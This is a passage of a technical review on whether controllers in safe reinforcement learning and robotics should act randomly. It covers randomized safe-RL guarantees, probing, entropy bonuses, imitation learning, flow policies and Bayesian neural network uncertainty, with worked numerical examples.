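Stradi and colleagues prove that S-OPS is safe in every run with probability at least 1 − 5δ, where the engineer chooses δ. "Safe" here means that the average cost over the coin toss, the actions and the environment is within the limit. In the first run of the example, S-OPS has an 11 per cent chance of using the ambitious policy, which may have a cost of 10, five times the limit. The 1 − 5δ is the probability that the ranges calculated from the data are correct, not the probability that a given run stays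 within the limit.

This definition of safety counts only overruns and doesn't let a low-harm run offset a high-harm one, because avoiding a collision doesn't undo an earlier crash. The coin toss allows similar offsetting within a single run, where an eight-in-nine chance of a low-harm policy makes up for a one-in-nine chance of a high-harm one. A fixed timetable that used the high-harm policy once every nine runs would cause the same average harm, but that one run would violate the definition. The timetable doesn't affect how harmful each policy is, so for safety the coin mainly changes how the harm is counted. The coin is better justified for the task losses, because an opponent who sets those losses could exploit a predictable timetable.

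Earlier research cited by Stradi and colleagues shows that without a known safe policy, a learner can't both stay safe from the first run and learn efficiently, even in very simple problems. The bound on the reward lost during learning also depends on the policy's safety margin, α − β. When the margin is below 1, the bound contains a factor of 1/(α − β)², which is 100 times as large at a margin of 0.1 as at a margin of 1. If a safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, another algorithm from Stradi and colleagues uses a limited number of runs to find one. The total overrun then stays below a fixed amount however long learning continues, but the early runs may be unsafe.

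### A coin toss in place of a missing action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) applies a similar idea to individual steps. Its deterministic algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, starts from an action known to be safe in each state and gradually moves towards less conservative ones. The algorithm assumes, roughly, that every mixture of the safe action and another available action is also available. The randomized variant, RSLUCB-QVI, drops this assumption, but its constraint holds only for the average cost at each step.

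Suppose a heater adds one unit of risk per unit of power, and the limit is 2 units of risk per step. If the power can take any value from 0 to 10, a deterministic controller can set it to 2 and meet the limit at every step. If the heater can only be off, at power 0, or on, at power 10, a random controller can switch it on with probability 0.2. The average risk is then 2, but the actual risk is 10 at one step in five.

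The random choice therefore needs a weaker assumption but gives a weaker guarantee. If the danger builds up slowly, as heat does in a large tank, the average may be what matters, and switching the heater on every fifth step would work just as well. If a single step at full power can cause an accident, the randomized guarantee doesn't address the danger, and a deterministic controller that stays at 0 is safer, even though it learns nothing about the heater.

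### Systems that change after deployment

The case for keeping the noise is strongest for systems that never stop changing. Motors wear out, tyres lose grip and loads shift. A controller that stops exploring may not detect these changes until its old settings have become dangerous. Engineers use the term dual control for the problem of steering a system while probing it for information.

An engineer runs the system x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), where a = 1.2 and b = 1, with the controller u = −0.7x. The engineer can observe x and u but doesn't know whether a and b have changed. Since x(t+1) = (a − 0.7b)x(t), the engineer can learn only that a − 0.7b = 0.5 from the data. The values a = 0.57 and b = 0.1 fit the data equally well. An engineer who believed those values and tried to cancel the deviation completely would raise the gain from 0.7 to 5.7. On the real system, this would make each deviation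 grow 4.5-fold per step.

The data can distinguish a from b if they satisfy a condition called persistent excitation. Let z(t) be the pair (x(t), u(t)). The condition holds if there are a window length m and a positive number c such that, for every unit vector v, the sum of (v·z(t))² over any m consecutive steps is at least c. This means the pair has to keep varying in every direction. Under u = −0.7x, the pair always lies on one line, so the condition fails.

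Adding a probe p(t) to the action, so that u = −0.7x + p, can solve this. If p is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the pair leaves the line and the engineer can estimate both numbers. A planned probe can do the same, but some patterns fail. If p alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the system settles into a cycle in which p = −1.5x, and the data lie on a line again. The repeating pattern +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 avoids this.

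The planned pattern uses less of the safety margin. Starting from 0, it moves the state at most 0.15, whereas random signs can move it almost 0.2. When the wind is slight, the pattern needs about 25 per cent more steps than the random probe to estimate b equally well. If the engineer increases the pattern's size to 0.133, which lets the state reach 0.2, it needs about 30 per cent fewer.

The difference grows when the system deteriorates, which is when probing matters most. Suppose b falls to 0.3, so deviations shrink by only 1 per cent per step. A random probe of size 0.1 can then carry the state from 0 past the safety limit of 1 if it has the same sign 41 times in a row. Such a run is extremely unlikely, but because it is possible, safety is no longer guaranteed with certainty. The planned four-step pattern moves the state by at most 0.06. A proof for the planned probe needs to track only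 the four positions in the pattern, so it adds far less work than a proof that includes a random number generator.

A fixed pattern can give a wrong estimate if a disturbance follows the same rhythm. If a nearby machine vibrates in the same four-step rhythm, adding 0.05 whenever the probe adds 0.1 and subtracting 0.05 whenever it subtracts 0.1, the engineer will estimate b as 1.5 instead of 1. Random signs would average out the vibration. So would a long list of signs drawn at random once, checked and stored in the controller, unless the disturbance happens to follow the list. The stored list keeps the controller deterministic, but a proof that ignores the order of the signs must still allow for a deviation of almost 0.2, as with random signs.

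When a controller must track thousands of unknown quantities, designing a short probing pattern by hand may be impractical. Noise provides variety with little planning, whether it is generated live or read from a stored list. The averaging argument also applies to probing if the engineer can assign probabilities to the likely changes and wants the best average result. The exception is when an opponent can read the list and tamper with the system to match it.

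## Robustness: training with noise and acting with noise

Researchers also credit noise with making controllers robust, meaning that they keep working when conditions differ from those in training. This can mean that training with noise produces a controller that tolerates disturbances, or that acting with noise provides the tolerance. Only the second is a reason to keep the noise after training.

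Suppose a robot has to drive past a ledge, and a learner chooses its distance from the edge. The penalty is 1 for each metre of detour and 100 for a fall. Without noise, the path with the lowest expected penalty runs along the edge. If training adds a Gaussian sideways error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, that path is about 35 cm from the edge. The table gives the chance of a fall if something then pushes the robot towards the edge.

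| Push | Trained without noise | Trained with noise, then switched off | Trained with noise, left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 30 cm | 100% | 0 | 32% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 100% | 71% |

Training with noise creates the safety margin, and leaving the noise on afterwards uses up part of it. Noise during operation helps only when a push exceeds the margin, in which case it makes a fall likely instead of certain.

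### A bonus for varied actions

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from entropy-regularized learning, which many papers call maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It pays the controller a bonus for varying its actions. The bonus depends on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss. The learner maximises

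J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(x(t), u(t)) + α · H(π(· | x(t))) ]

where r is the reward, H is the entropy of the action distribution and α sets the size of the bonus. For a single decision, the best controller gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α). If two actions earn 2 and 1, it takes the better one 73 per cent of the time for α = 1 and 99.995 per cent of the time for α = 0.1.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that such a controller tolerates certain changes in its environment. Suppose it learns under transition probabilities p, and an adversary then replaces them with p̃. Rewards are positive, a run has T steps, and α is 1. The learner must train on a more pessimistic reward than r:

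r̄ = (1/T) · ln r + H(next state | state, action)

The theorem then gives a lower bound on the controller's performance in the changed environment:

min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T · exp(J(π; p, r̄))

The adversary may choose any p̃ that satisfies

E[ Σₜ ln ∬ p(x′ | x(t), u) / p̃(x′ | x(t), u) du dx′ ] ≤ ε

The ratio is large where a transition that was likely in training has become rare. The adversary can use the budget ε to make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, ε is at least T times the controller's average entropy, so the budget is larger for more random controllers.

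These disturbances differ from those an engineer would normally specify. Eysenbach and Levine analyze a system with one state variable and Gaussian noise. If the adversary shifts every next state by β without changing the noise, the integral is infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover a constant shift such as a steady crosswind. It covers the shift only if the adversary also widens the noise, and the penalty then grows as β²/2. They caution that entropy-regularized learning may not be robust to the disturbance sets that robust control usually considers.

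The controller in the theorem acts randomly in operation. The guarantee concerns reward plus entropy, and a corollary concerns expected reward alone, so both are about averages. Neither limits the probability of entering an unsafe state.

### Obstacles that appear after training

Eysenbach and Levine also tested the idea in simulation. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal with nothing in the way, then placed three blocks across the middle of the direct path. A controller trained with almost no entropy bonus always used the same route and nearly always hit the blocks. The entropy-regularized controller used many routes and often got past.

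In another test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both kinds of controller succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-regularized controller still succeeded, and beyond 2 cm neither did.

These comparisons don't separate the effects of training with noise and acting with noise, because the entropy-regularized controller learned with more noise and also acts with it. Running it with the noise switched off would separate them. Training could plausibly explain the peg result, since a learner that has approached the hole in many ways has practised more corrections. The blocks result is better evidence that acting with noise helps, because a controller that always takes the same route through the middle fails every time.

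The benefit of choosing a route at random depends on how the obstacle gets there. Suppose an obstacle blocks one of ten routes. A controller that picks a route at random gets through 90 per cent of the time, wherever the obstacle is. A controller with a fixed route does equally well on average if the obstacle is equally likely to be on any route. The random choice has an advantage when the obstacle is on the fixed route, as the blocks were. If a collision does no damage, a deterministic controller that switches to the next route after hitting something needs at most two attempts.

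The amount of noise also has to suit the state. In Eysenbach and Levine's navigation task, the entropy-regularized controller acted almost deterministically near costly areas and varied its path later on. A standard controller with the same Gaussian noise added everywhere could get around a new obstacle but also strayed into the costly areas.

### When the bonus misleads the learner

A robot can keep a safety margin only where it has room for one. If the robot at the ledge has to cross a plank 20 cm wide, a sideways error with a standard deviation of 10 cm makes it fall about a third of the time. A learner that trains with this noise may avoid the plank, although a noiseless controller could cross it.

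*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) analyses this problem with a small example. An action is a number between −1 and 1. Negative actions lead to a good state and the others to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other action loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. The best controller goes to the good state and then acts precisely.

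With α = 1, however, the learned value of going to the good state is −0.60 and that of going to the bad state is −0.30, because actions can vary freely in the bad state without further penalty. The optimal entropy-regularized controller therefore goes to the bad state 57 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained a controller with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used entropy-regularized algorithm, and its actions settled around the middle of the wrong half of the action range. Switching off the noise would not fix this controller, because its average action always leads to the bad state.

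With a smaller bonus, α = 0.1, the two values become about 0.83 and −0.92, and the learner prefers the good state. But Zhang and colleagues show that for any α, some choice of rewards causes the same problem. They also prove that adding suitable intermediate states to any task can make the entropy-regularized optimum as bad as the worst controller for the original task, while the true optimum keeps its value. More training doesn't help, because the problem is in the objective.

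They then compared SAC with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they ran without an entropy bonus, on six simulated tasks with five random seeds.

| SAC did worse than PPO | SAC did better than PPO |
|---|---|
| Steering a fast car along a curved track | Balancing a two-link arm |
| Flying a quadrotor along a path | Getting round a wall |
| Walking a four-legged robot | Making a one-legged robot hop |

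SAC learned to fly a simplified quadrotor with two of its rotors switched off but failed when it had to control all four. In the driving task, at one point when the car was about to leave the track, the SAC controller steered further away, while the PPO controller braked and steered back. Tuning α automatically helped in some of the hard tasks but never beat PPO on them. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training a second value estimate without the bonus and using it wherever the two estimates differed strongly, which mostly corrected the failures in the driving and quadrotor tasks.

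PPO also draws random actions while it learns, so the experiments compare two ways of training with noise, not a random controller with a deterministic one. They measure reward and provide no safety guarantee. They do show that an entropy bonus can leave a controller less precise than it needs to be, even if the engineer plans to remove the noise later.

### A random output when learning from fixed data

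Liu, Guo and colleagues provide more direct support for random controllers in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained controllers using only recorded runs. Their network takes a target reward, a target safety cost and the recent states and actions, and outputs a Gaussian distribution from which the controller draws its next action. They also trained a version that outputs a single action.

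The table gives the average safety cost on five simulated tasks, scaled so that 1 is the limit, with the reward in brackets. Each figure is an average over 20 runs for each of three random seeds.

| Task | Random output | Deterministic output |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 (89.8) | 1.42 (94.2) |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 (89.5) | 1.43 (89.5) |
| Car-Run | 0.45 (99.0) | 17.53 (101.5) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 (73.0) | 1.00 (76.4) |
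| Drone-Run | 0.58 (63.6) | 1.36 (68.4) |
| Average | 0.72 (83.0) | 4.55 (86.0) |

The random version had the lower cost in every task, but Car-Run accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the average cost is 0.79 for the random version and 1.30 for the deterministic one. The limit was 10 violations per run, so the deterministic car committed about 175 in a run of 200 steps. Driving slightly too fast throughout would produce about that many, so a small constant error could explain the largest difference in the table. The deterministic version also earned more reward in four tasks and the same in the fifth, so it may simply have accepted more violations in exchange for reward.

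Liu and colleagues conjecture that the deterministic version is harmed more than the random one by actions missing from the data. In their example, three actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two are safe and appear in the data. The third has a cost of 10 and doesn't appear, so the learner may extrapolate from the other two that it earns the most and, wrongly, that it is safe. A deterministic controller would then always take it, at a cost of 10, while one that chooses actions in proportion to reward would take it half the time, at an average cost of 5.

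The example supports staying close to the data more than it supports randomness. A deterministic controller that considers only recorded actions would take the second action and incur no cost. A random output is also not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues kept the random output but removed a step that relabels training runs to give the cost target priority over the reward target, the average cost rose to 1.54. Removing the entropy bonus instead barely changed the cost (0.74).

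Three tests could settle the matter. Running the trained random version on its average action would show whether the benefit comes from training or from operation. Lowering the deterministic version's target cost until both versions earn the same reward would show whether it is less safe or only takes more risk to earn more reward. Measuring how far each action lies from the actions recorded in similar states would test the conjecture, which predicts more violations where that distance is large. The existing evidence consists of measured averages for a controller that acts at random, not a formal guarantee.

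### Small errors in imitation

Imitating an expert from fixed data poses a further difficulty. Small mistakes take the learner to states that the expert never visited, where its next mistakes may be larger. If a deviation grows by 20 per cent per step, 1 mm becomes about 1.5 m after 40 steps, compared with 4 cm if each step added another millimetre.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even when disturbances die out quickly, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. In the tasks they construct, the expert is smooth and deterministic, but a smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from demonstrations can make errors in operation that exceed those achievable on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

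The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is controlling. Each expert's rule stabilises its own system but not the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate neither expert. Any smooth rule that matches the demonstrations destabilises one of the two systems. The argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics.

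Adding noise during operation doesn't necessarily help, because the same bound applies to an imitator of the form μ(x) + ε if ε has the same distribution in every state. To avoid the bound, an imitator needs randomness that depends strongly on the state, abrupt changes in its actions, or memory. One form of memory is action chunking, where the controller plans several actions and carries them out before observing the state again. A deterministic controller can also use abrupt changes and chunking, so the theorem doesn't imply that randomness is necessary.

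Another solution is to vary the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple imitation limits the growth of errors if the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out. An engineer could obtain such data by varying the starting states or disturbing the expert while recording, and the finished controller could still be deterministic. The result bounds the imitation error but not the probability of entering an unsafe state.

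In another experiment, imitators controlled a system designed to be difficult. A deterministic network trained to minimise squared error accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates its actions from random noise, did better, and improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time. However, applying no control, or purely random control, eventually beat all the learned controllers, because the system settles by itself.

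### Passing on the left or on the right

Robotics researchers often give a different reason for using random policies. People solve the same task in several ways, and averaging them can be dangerous, as in the earlier example with the post. Suppose an obstacle extends 1 metre to either side of a car's path, and human drivers pass it 2 metres to the left or 2 metres to the right. A deterministic network that minimises squared error learns the average. If half the drivers go each way, the average is straight ahead. If 70 per cent go left, the average is 0.8 metres to the left, and the car still hits the obstacle. The average clears the obstacle only if more than 75 per cent of drivers choose the same side.

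In this example, a deterministic controller that always passes 2 metres to the left never hits the obstacle, and neither does one that picks a side at random and keeps to it. But if the drivers' paths scatter around each route with a standard deviation of 40 cm, a controller that reproduces the scatter hits the obstacle about 0.6 per cent of the time, while one that follows the centre of either route remains safe.

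A random controller also has to stick to its choice. Suppose the car moves 20 cm left or right at each of ten steps, depending on a new toss of a fair coin. The moves mostly cancel, and the car clears the obstacle in only 11 per cent of runs.

Suppose a deterministic controller passes the obstacle on the left when the car starts far to the left and on the right when it starts far to the right. If small changes in the starting position cause only small changes in the path, the car will hit the obstacle from some starting position in between. To avoid this, the controller must either always pass on the same side or switch sides abruptly at some starting position.

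### Robot policies that start from noise

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether generative robot policies succeed because they can represent several solutions. They studied flow policies, in which a network turns a random vector z into an action in nine steps. For a fixed z, the action depends only on the observation. Setting z to zero therefore makes the policy deterministic without changing the trained network, which isolates the effect of acting with noise.

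The comparison covers a random z, z = 0 and the average action over 64 random draws on three simulated tasks. The figures are success rates.

| Task | Random z | z = 0 | Average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (several household subtasks) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang (a precise insertion) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Switching off the noise made almost no difference. Even averaging did little harm, contrary to what the left-or-right example suggests, because the networks had not learned separate solutions. Pan and colleagues looked at a symmetrical position in Push-T where the robot could equally well go left or right, and all the sampled actions went to the same side.

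They also compared flow policies with deterministic regression policies that used the same network designs. Across 28 benchmarks, flow policies were more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. To remove the variation between human demonstrators, they recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy with z = 0. Flow succeeded 78 per cent of the time and regression 58 per cent with the original human data, compared with 72 and 64 per cent with the deterministic data. Flow still did better, so multiple solutions in the data can't be the whole explanation. But the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so variation in the human data may explain part of flow's original advantage.

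Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to combining noise during training with computing the action in several steps, each with its own training signal. Neither by itself improved on regression. Their own policy, which trains with noise, runs without it and computes its action in only two steps, essentially matched the flow policies. They argue that the combination helps the network produce plausible actions in unfamiliar situations.

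Simchowitz and Pfrommer also co-wrote this paper. Its findings are compatible with the theorem on imitation errors because the theorem concerns the worst case among specially constructed systems, while the benchmarks are ordinary robot tasks. On those tasks, a network trained with noise could act without it with little or no loss in performance.

The benchmarks measure task success, not safety, and the comparison comes with no formal guarantee, but it still matters for verification. In a flow policy, z has as many components as the planned sequence of actions. For eight actions of seven numbers each, a random z adds 56 inputs to the proof, all unbounded if z is Gaussian. Setting z to zero removes these inputs, and the two-step policy also reduces the number of network passes the proof has to cover from nine to two.

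## Caution: whether uncertain weights make a controller careful

The random vector in a flow policy carries no information about the task, so an engineer can set it to zero and lose little. The random weights of a BNN are different, because their spread should reflect what the training data left open. Lechner and colleagues call BNNs very appealing for robotics and medicine, where uncertainty is central to the data. This suggests an argument that random weights make a controller careful:

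1. Where training data are scarce, the posterior allows many different networks.
2. Those networks give widely scattered actions.
3. The scatter is therefore a sign of an unfamiliar situation.
4. So a controller that draws its weights from the posterior acts carefully there.

Uncertain weights don't by themselves make a controller careful. A controller that draws one set of weights computes one action without comparing it with the actions other draws would produce, so it has no measure of how much those actions vary. Being careful means choosing actions that do little harm if a prediction is wrong. A random draw doesn't favour such actions, and it makes behaviour most erratic where data are scarcest.

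The scatter also depends on the data rather than the danger. An unfamiliar empty car park and an unfamiliar cliff edge can produce the same spread of steering angles. The entropy-regularized controller in Eysenbach and Levine's navigation task learned to vary its actions less near penalized areas, but drawing weights from a posterior doesn't make this adjustment. A certified weight box limits how far the draws can stray, but their scatter within the box still doesn't depend on the danger.

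### Four controllers from one posterior

A car travelling at 20 m/s is just over 40 metres from an object ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at about 5 m/s² on average. Suppose the posterior contains five equally likely networks, which choose decelerations of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s² respectively.

If the object is a stopped car like those in the training data, all five networks choose 6, and the controlled car stops after 33 metres. If it is an overturned trailer, which the training data don't contain, the networks choose 0, 0, 2, 6 and 8. The controller makes a new decision every 10 metres, and for simplicity each network keeps the same choice throughout the approach.

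An engineer can turn these five networks into a controller in several ways. The first controller in the table draws one network for each decision. The second applies the average of the five decelerations. The third applies the smallest deceleration that is enough according to every network. The fourth applies the average unless the standard deviation of the five choices exceeds 1 m/s², when it brakes at 8 m/s². For the trailer, the standard deviation is 3.25 m/s².

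| Controller | Deceleration for the trailer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per decision | 0, 2, 6 or 8, at random | Stops in time in 18% of runs |
| Average action | 3.2 | Hits the trailer at about 12 m/s |
| Worst-case action | 8 | Stops after 25 m |
| Threshold rule | 8 | Stops after 25 m |

Only the first controller is random, and the cautious ones are the last two. The first usually crashes because its draws tend to average out over the four decisions, and the average deceleration isn't enough to stop in time. In about 3 per cent of runs, it doesn't brake at all. A controller that drew one network for the whole approach would stop in time in 40 per cent of runs and hit the trailer at full speed in another 40 per cent.

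The two cautious rules can also give different results. If the networks output 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4, the worst-case controller would brake at 4 and crash, while the threshold rule would brake at 8, harder than any of the networks' outputs. But if 99 networks out of 100 output 0 and one output 8, the standard deviation would be only 0.8, so the threshold rule would hardly brake, while the worst-case controller would brake at 8.

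Both rules also brake hard for an unfamiliar plastic bag, which is dangerous if a lorry is following closely. Neither helps if all the networks wrongly choose 0, so their caution depends on the first step of the argument, that the posterior is wide where data are scarce.

### Gaps between the data

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a typical neural network, so engineers use approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is accurate but slow, and generates a long series of weight vectors whose distribution approaches the posterior. Mean-field variational inference is faster and fits an independent bell curve to each weight. Monte Carlo dropout, also fast, randomly switches off neurons while the network is in use.

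The two fast methods, dropout and mean-field inference, can understate uncertainty in gaps between data points. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Suppose such a network learns to brake from data recorded at 30 and 90 km/h, and its output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at both speeds. At 60 km/h, where it has no data, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.1 with dropout on the hidden neurons. With mean-field inference, it can't exceed 0.14 if the engineer scales the input so that 60 km/h corresponds to zero. No choice of prior or training method can remove these limits.

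The reason is easiest to see for dropout. If the first layer is fixed and the output weights wᵢ and bias b are independent, the variance of the output is

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] · hᵢ(x)² + Var[b]

where hᵢ(x) is the value of hidden neuron i. As the input moves along a line, each hᵢ is zero on one side of some point and rises in a straight line on the other. Its square is therefore convex, and so is the sum, which means the variance can't bulge upwards between two points. Correlations between the weights would add terms that can be negative, and the variance could then rise in a gap.

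Foong and colleagues checked that the fault lies in the approximations. They trained networks with 50 hidden neurons on two separate clusters of data. HMC and exact inference in an infinitely wide network both gave predictions with a much larger spread between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as near them.

Networks with two hidden layers can in principle represent any continuous pattern of spread, even with the fast approximations, but training doesn't find the right one. In the experiments, both fast methods often underestimated the standard deviation between the clusters by a factor of about ten, and adding layers didn't help. When Foong and colleagues started training from a network with the correct spread, further training removed that spread.

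They also measured the practical effect on a 14-dimensional dataset about ship propulsion. Each learner started with five data points and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the point where its predictions had the largest spread. With exact inference in the infinitely wide network, this reduced the test error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for points chosen at random. With mean-field inference and one hidden layer, the error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random points, on a scale where always predicting zero scores about 1. Choosing points by spread had led this learner away from whole clusters it needed to learn about. With four hidden layers, it did about as well as random choice (0.31 against 0.32).

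A threshold rule that relied on such a posterior would not trigger in the gaps. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem, because the standard splits of a popular collection of test datasets don't adequately check for it, according to *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). The paper found that the linearised Laplace approximation, a decades-old method, does much better in the gaps but is harder to scale to large networks.

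### A wide posterior can make predictions worse

A more accurate posterior does widen, but this can make its predictions worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trained BNNs with HMC to classify images. On ordinary test images, the average prediction of the sampled networks was over 5 per cent more accurate than that of a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated images, the averaged prediction was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the single network.

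The explanation starts with pixels that are black in every training image, like those in the corners of scanned digits. Because these pixels are always zero, their weights have no effect on the network's output during training, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. If the pixels light up later, the network multiplies them by weights drawn at random from that prior. Suppose 100 such pixels rise to half brightness and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.2. The input to a neuron then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 × √100 = 1. A single network trained conventionally ignores these pixels, because the penalty on large weights pushes the unused ones to zero.

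The same happens whenever the training inputs all satisfy some linear equation, for example if two sensors always gave the same reading. Only the prior then limits how the network responds when the readings differ. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to images of digits. Noise in directions where the training images hardly varied damaged the BNN's performance but not the single network's, while noise in the directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

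These results support the first three steps of the caution argument and count against the fourth. The sampled networks' outputs do spread out when the input is new, but acting on a single draw, or on the average, can be worse than using a conventional network. An engineer could instead let the conventional network control the system and use the posterior only as an alarm. The experiments measure the accuracy of classifiers and don't test this design. HMC also takes a lot of computation, and even on small networks it ran for several hours on eight powerful processors.

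Making a BNN's predictions more stable may also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Izmailov and colleagues improved the BNNs with a prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions in which the training inputs don't vary. The sampled networks then agree more when the input changes in one of those directions, so a rule that measures their disagreement is less likely to detect the change. A group of conventionally trained networks has the same limitation. In the idealised case that Izmailov and colleagues analyse, the change doesn't affect any network's output, so it can't make the networks disagree.

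### Warnings in driving experiments

Michelmore and colleagues used the posterior as an alarm in their driving experiments. Their simulated car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. If fewer than 70% of the sampled networks gave a steering angle close to the chosen one, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 60%, it braked and asked the operator to take over. The car also slowed down when a second measure of uncertainty was high.

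In unfamiliar conditions, these rules raised the estimated probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of error of 0.05. In the conditions used for training, the car still avoided every collision and never asked the operator to take over, so the rules didn't just stop it everywhere. The improvement came from the warnings, because the car didn't draw its actions from the posterior. The posterior was a mean-field approximation. It evidently widened enough in this test, but the test doesn't show whether it would do so in a gap between two kinds of training data.

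Michelmore and colleagues also tested the three kinds of posterior at a roundabout, without warnings and in several kinds of weather. The probability of staying within the safe boundaries was 0.77 for HMC, 0.91 for mean-field inference and 0.58 for dropout. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, but failed badly in rain. They attribute HMC's departures from the safe area to its wide variance, but note that the same variance can help avoid collisions.

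A warning can also change a robot's plans gradually. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) let a small drone and a model car learn to avoid obstacles by colliding with them, preferably at low speed. A group of networks predicted from the camera image whether a planned sequence of movements would end in a collision. Each network had its own random sample of the training data and also used dropout. The planner then calculated a cautious collision probability

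p = L(m + λs)

where m is the average score of the networks, s is their standard deviation, λ sets the degree of caution, and L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns a score into a probability. With m = −3 and λ = 1, the result is 8 per cent if the networks mostly agree (s = 0.5) and 50 per cent if they disagree strongly (s = 3). The planner multiplied p by a penalty proportional to the square of the speed, added the cost of missing the target speed and chose the cheapest of a fixed list of movements. Disagreement therefore made it slow down.

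To test whether the disagreement itself mattered or only the extra pessimism, Kahn and colleagues replaced λs with a constant in simulation. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone slower at its task without making it safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer but badly reduced its performance. Using the actual spread gave a better trade-off between safety and performance. Raising the penalty for collisions didn't make training safer. The benefit therefore came from adding more pessimism where the disagreement was larger.

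Tests on real machines gave similar but less certain results. The drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. The model car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as without the warning, but Kahn and colleagues ran each version only twice. They caution that the method depends strongly on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the networks' predictions differ too little, the robot may crash at speed, and if they differ too much, it never speeds up.

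*Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (Amini and Soleimany, 2018) likewise uses a steering network's uncertainty to support a human driver who shares control with it. These three studies show that caution is possible without acting on a single random draw, but none compares its warning with a controller that does act on one, so they don't measure what the draw would add.

### Placing the uncertainty in a model of the system

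An engineer can also use several networks to predict the result of an action rather than to choose one. Suppose the five networks in the braking example are models of the car and the object, and they predict that the necessary deceleration is 0, 0, 2, 6 and 8. Braking at 2 is then enough with probability 60 per cent, braking at 6 with 80 per cent and braking at 8 with 100 per cent. A controller that maximises this probability brakes at 8. If a controller instead draws a model at random and brakes as hard as that model requires, it succeeds only 64 per cent of the time. A wide posterior does make the maximising controller cautious, because that controller chooses the action that works under as many models as possible.

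*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* turns this idea into a formal guarantee. A BNN learns from data how the system moves, and a deterministic controller chooses the actions. The backward recursion for reach-avoid problems then gives the probability of safely reaching a target by averaging over the next states that the BNN predicts.

The software can't compute this average exactly, so it divides the states into small cells and works backwards from the target. For each cell, it draws weight vectors from the posterior and places a small box around each vector. It keeps a box if every network with weights in the box leads from every state in the cell to cells with a high enough bound. If the boxes it keeps contain 90 per cent of the posterior probability and lead to cells with a bound of at least 0.95, the new bound is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, less a small allowance for noise.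 To improve the controller, the software tries 100 actions in each cell and keeps the one that gives the highest bound.

In the main experiments, an object has to move around obstacles in a plane. Two state variables give its position and two give its velocity. The table compares controllers trained only for reward with controllers chosen to maximise the bound. The bounds are averages over all cells, and the success rates come from 500 simulated runs.

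| Obstacle layout | Bound, trained for reward | Bound, maximised | Success, trained for reward | Success, maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.21 | 0.79 | 79% | 94% |
| Three obstacles | 0.19 | 0.60 | 81% | 94% |
| Five interleaved triangles | 0.19 | 0.71 | 82% | 100% |

Maximising the bound thus improved the actual success rate as well as the proven minimum. However, the calculation takes a lot of computing time. On 90 processor cores, certifying a controller over 50 steps took about six hours, and constructing one took eight. Deeper models also loosened the bound, which fell from 0.81 with one hidden layer to 0.62 with three. Drawing more weight vectors raised the three-layer bound to 0.87 but took one and a half times the computing time.

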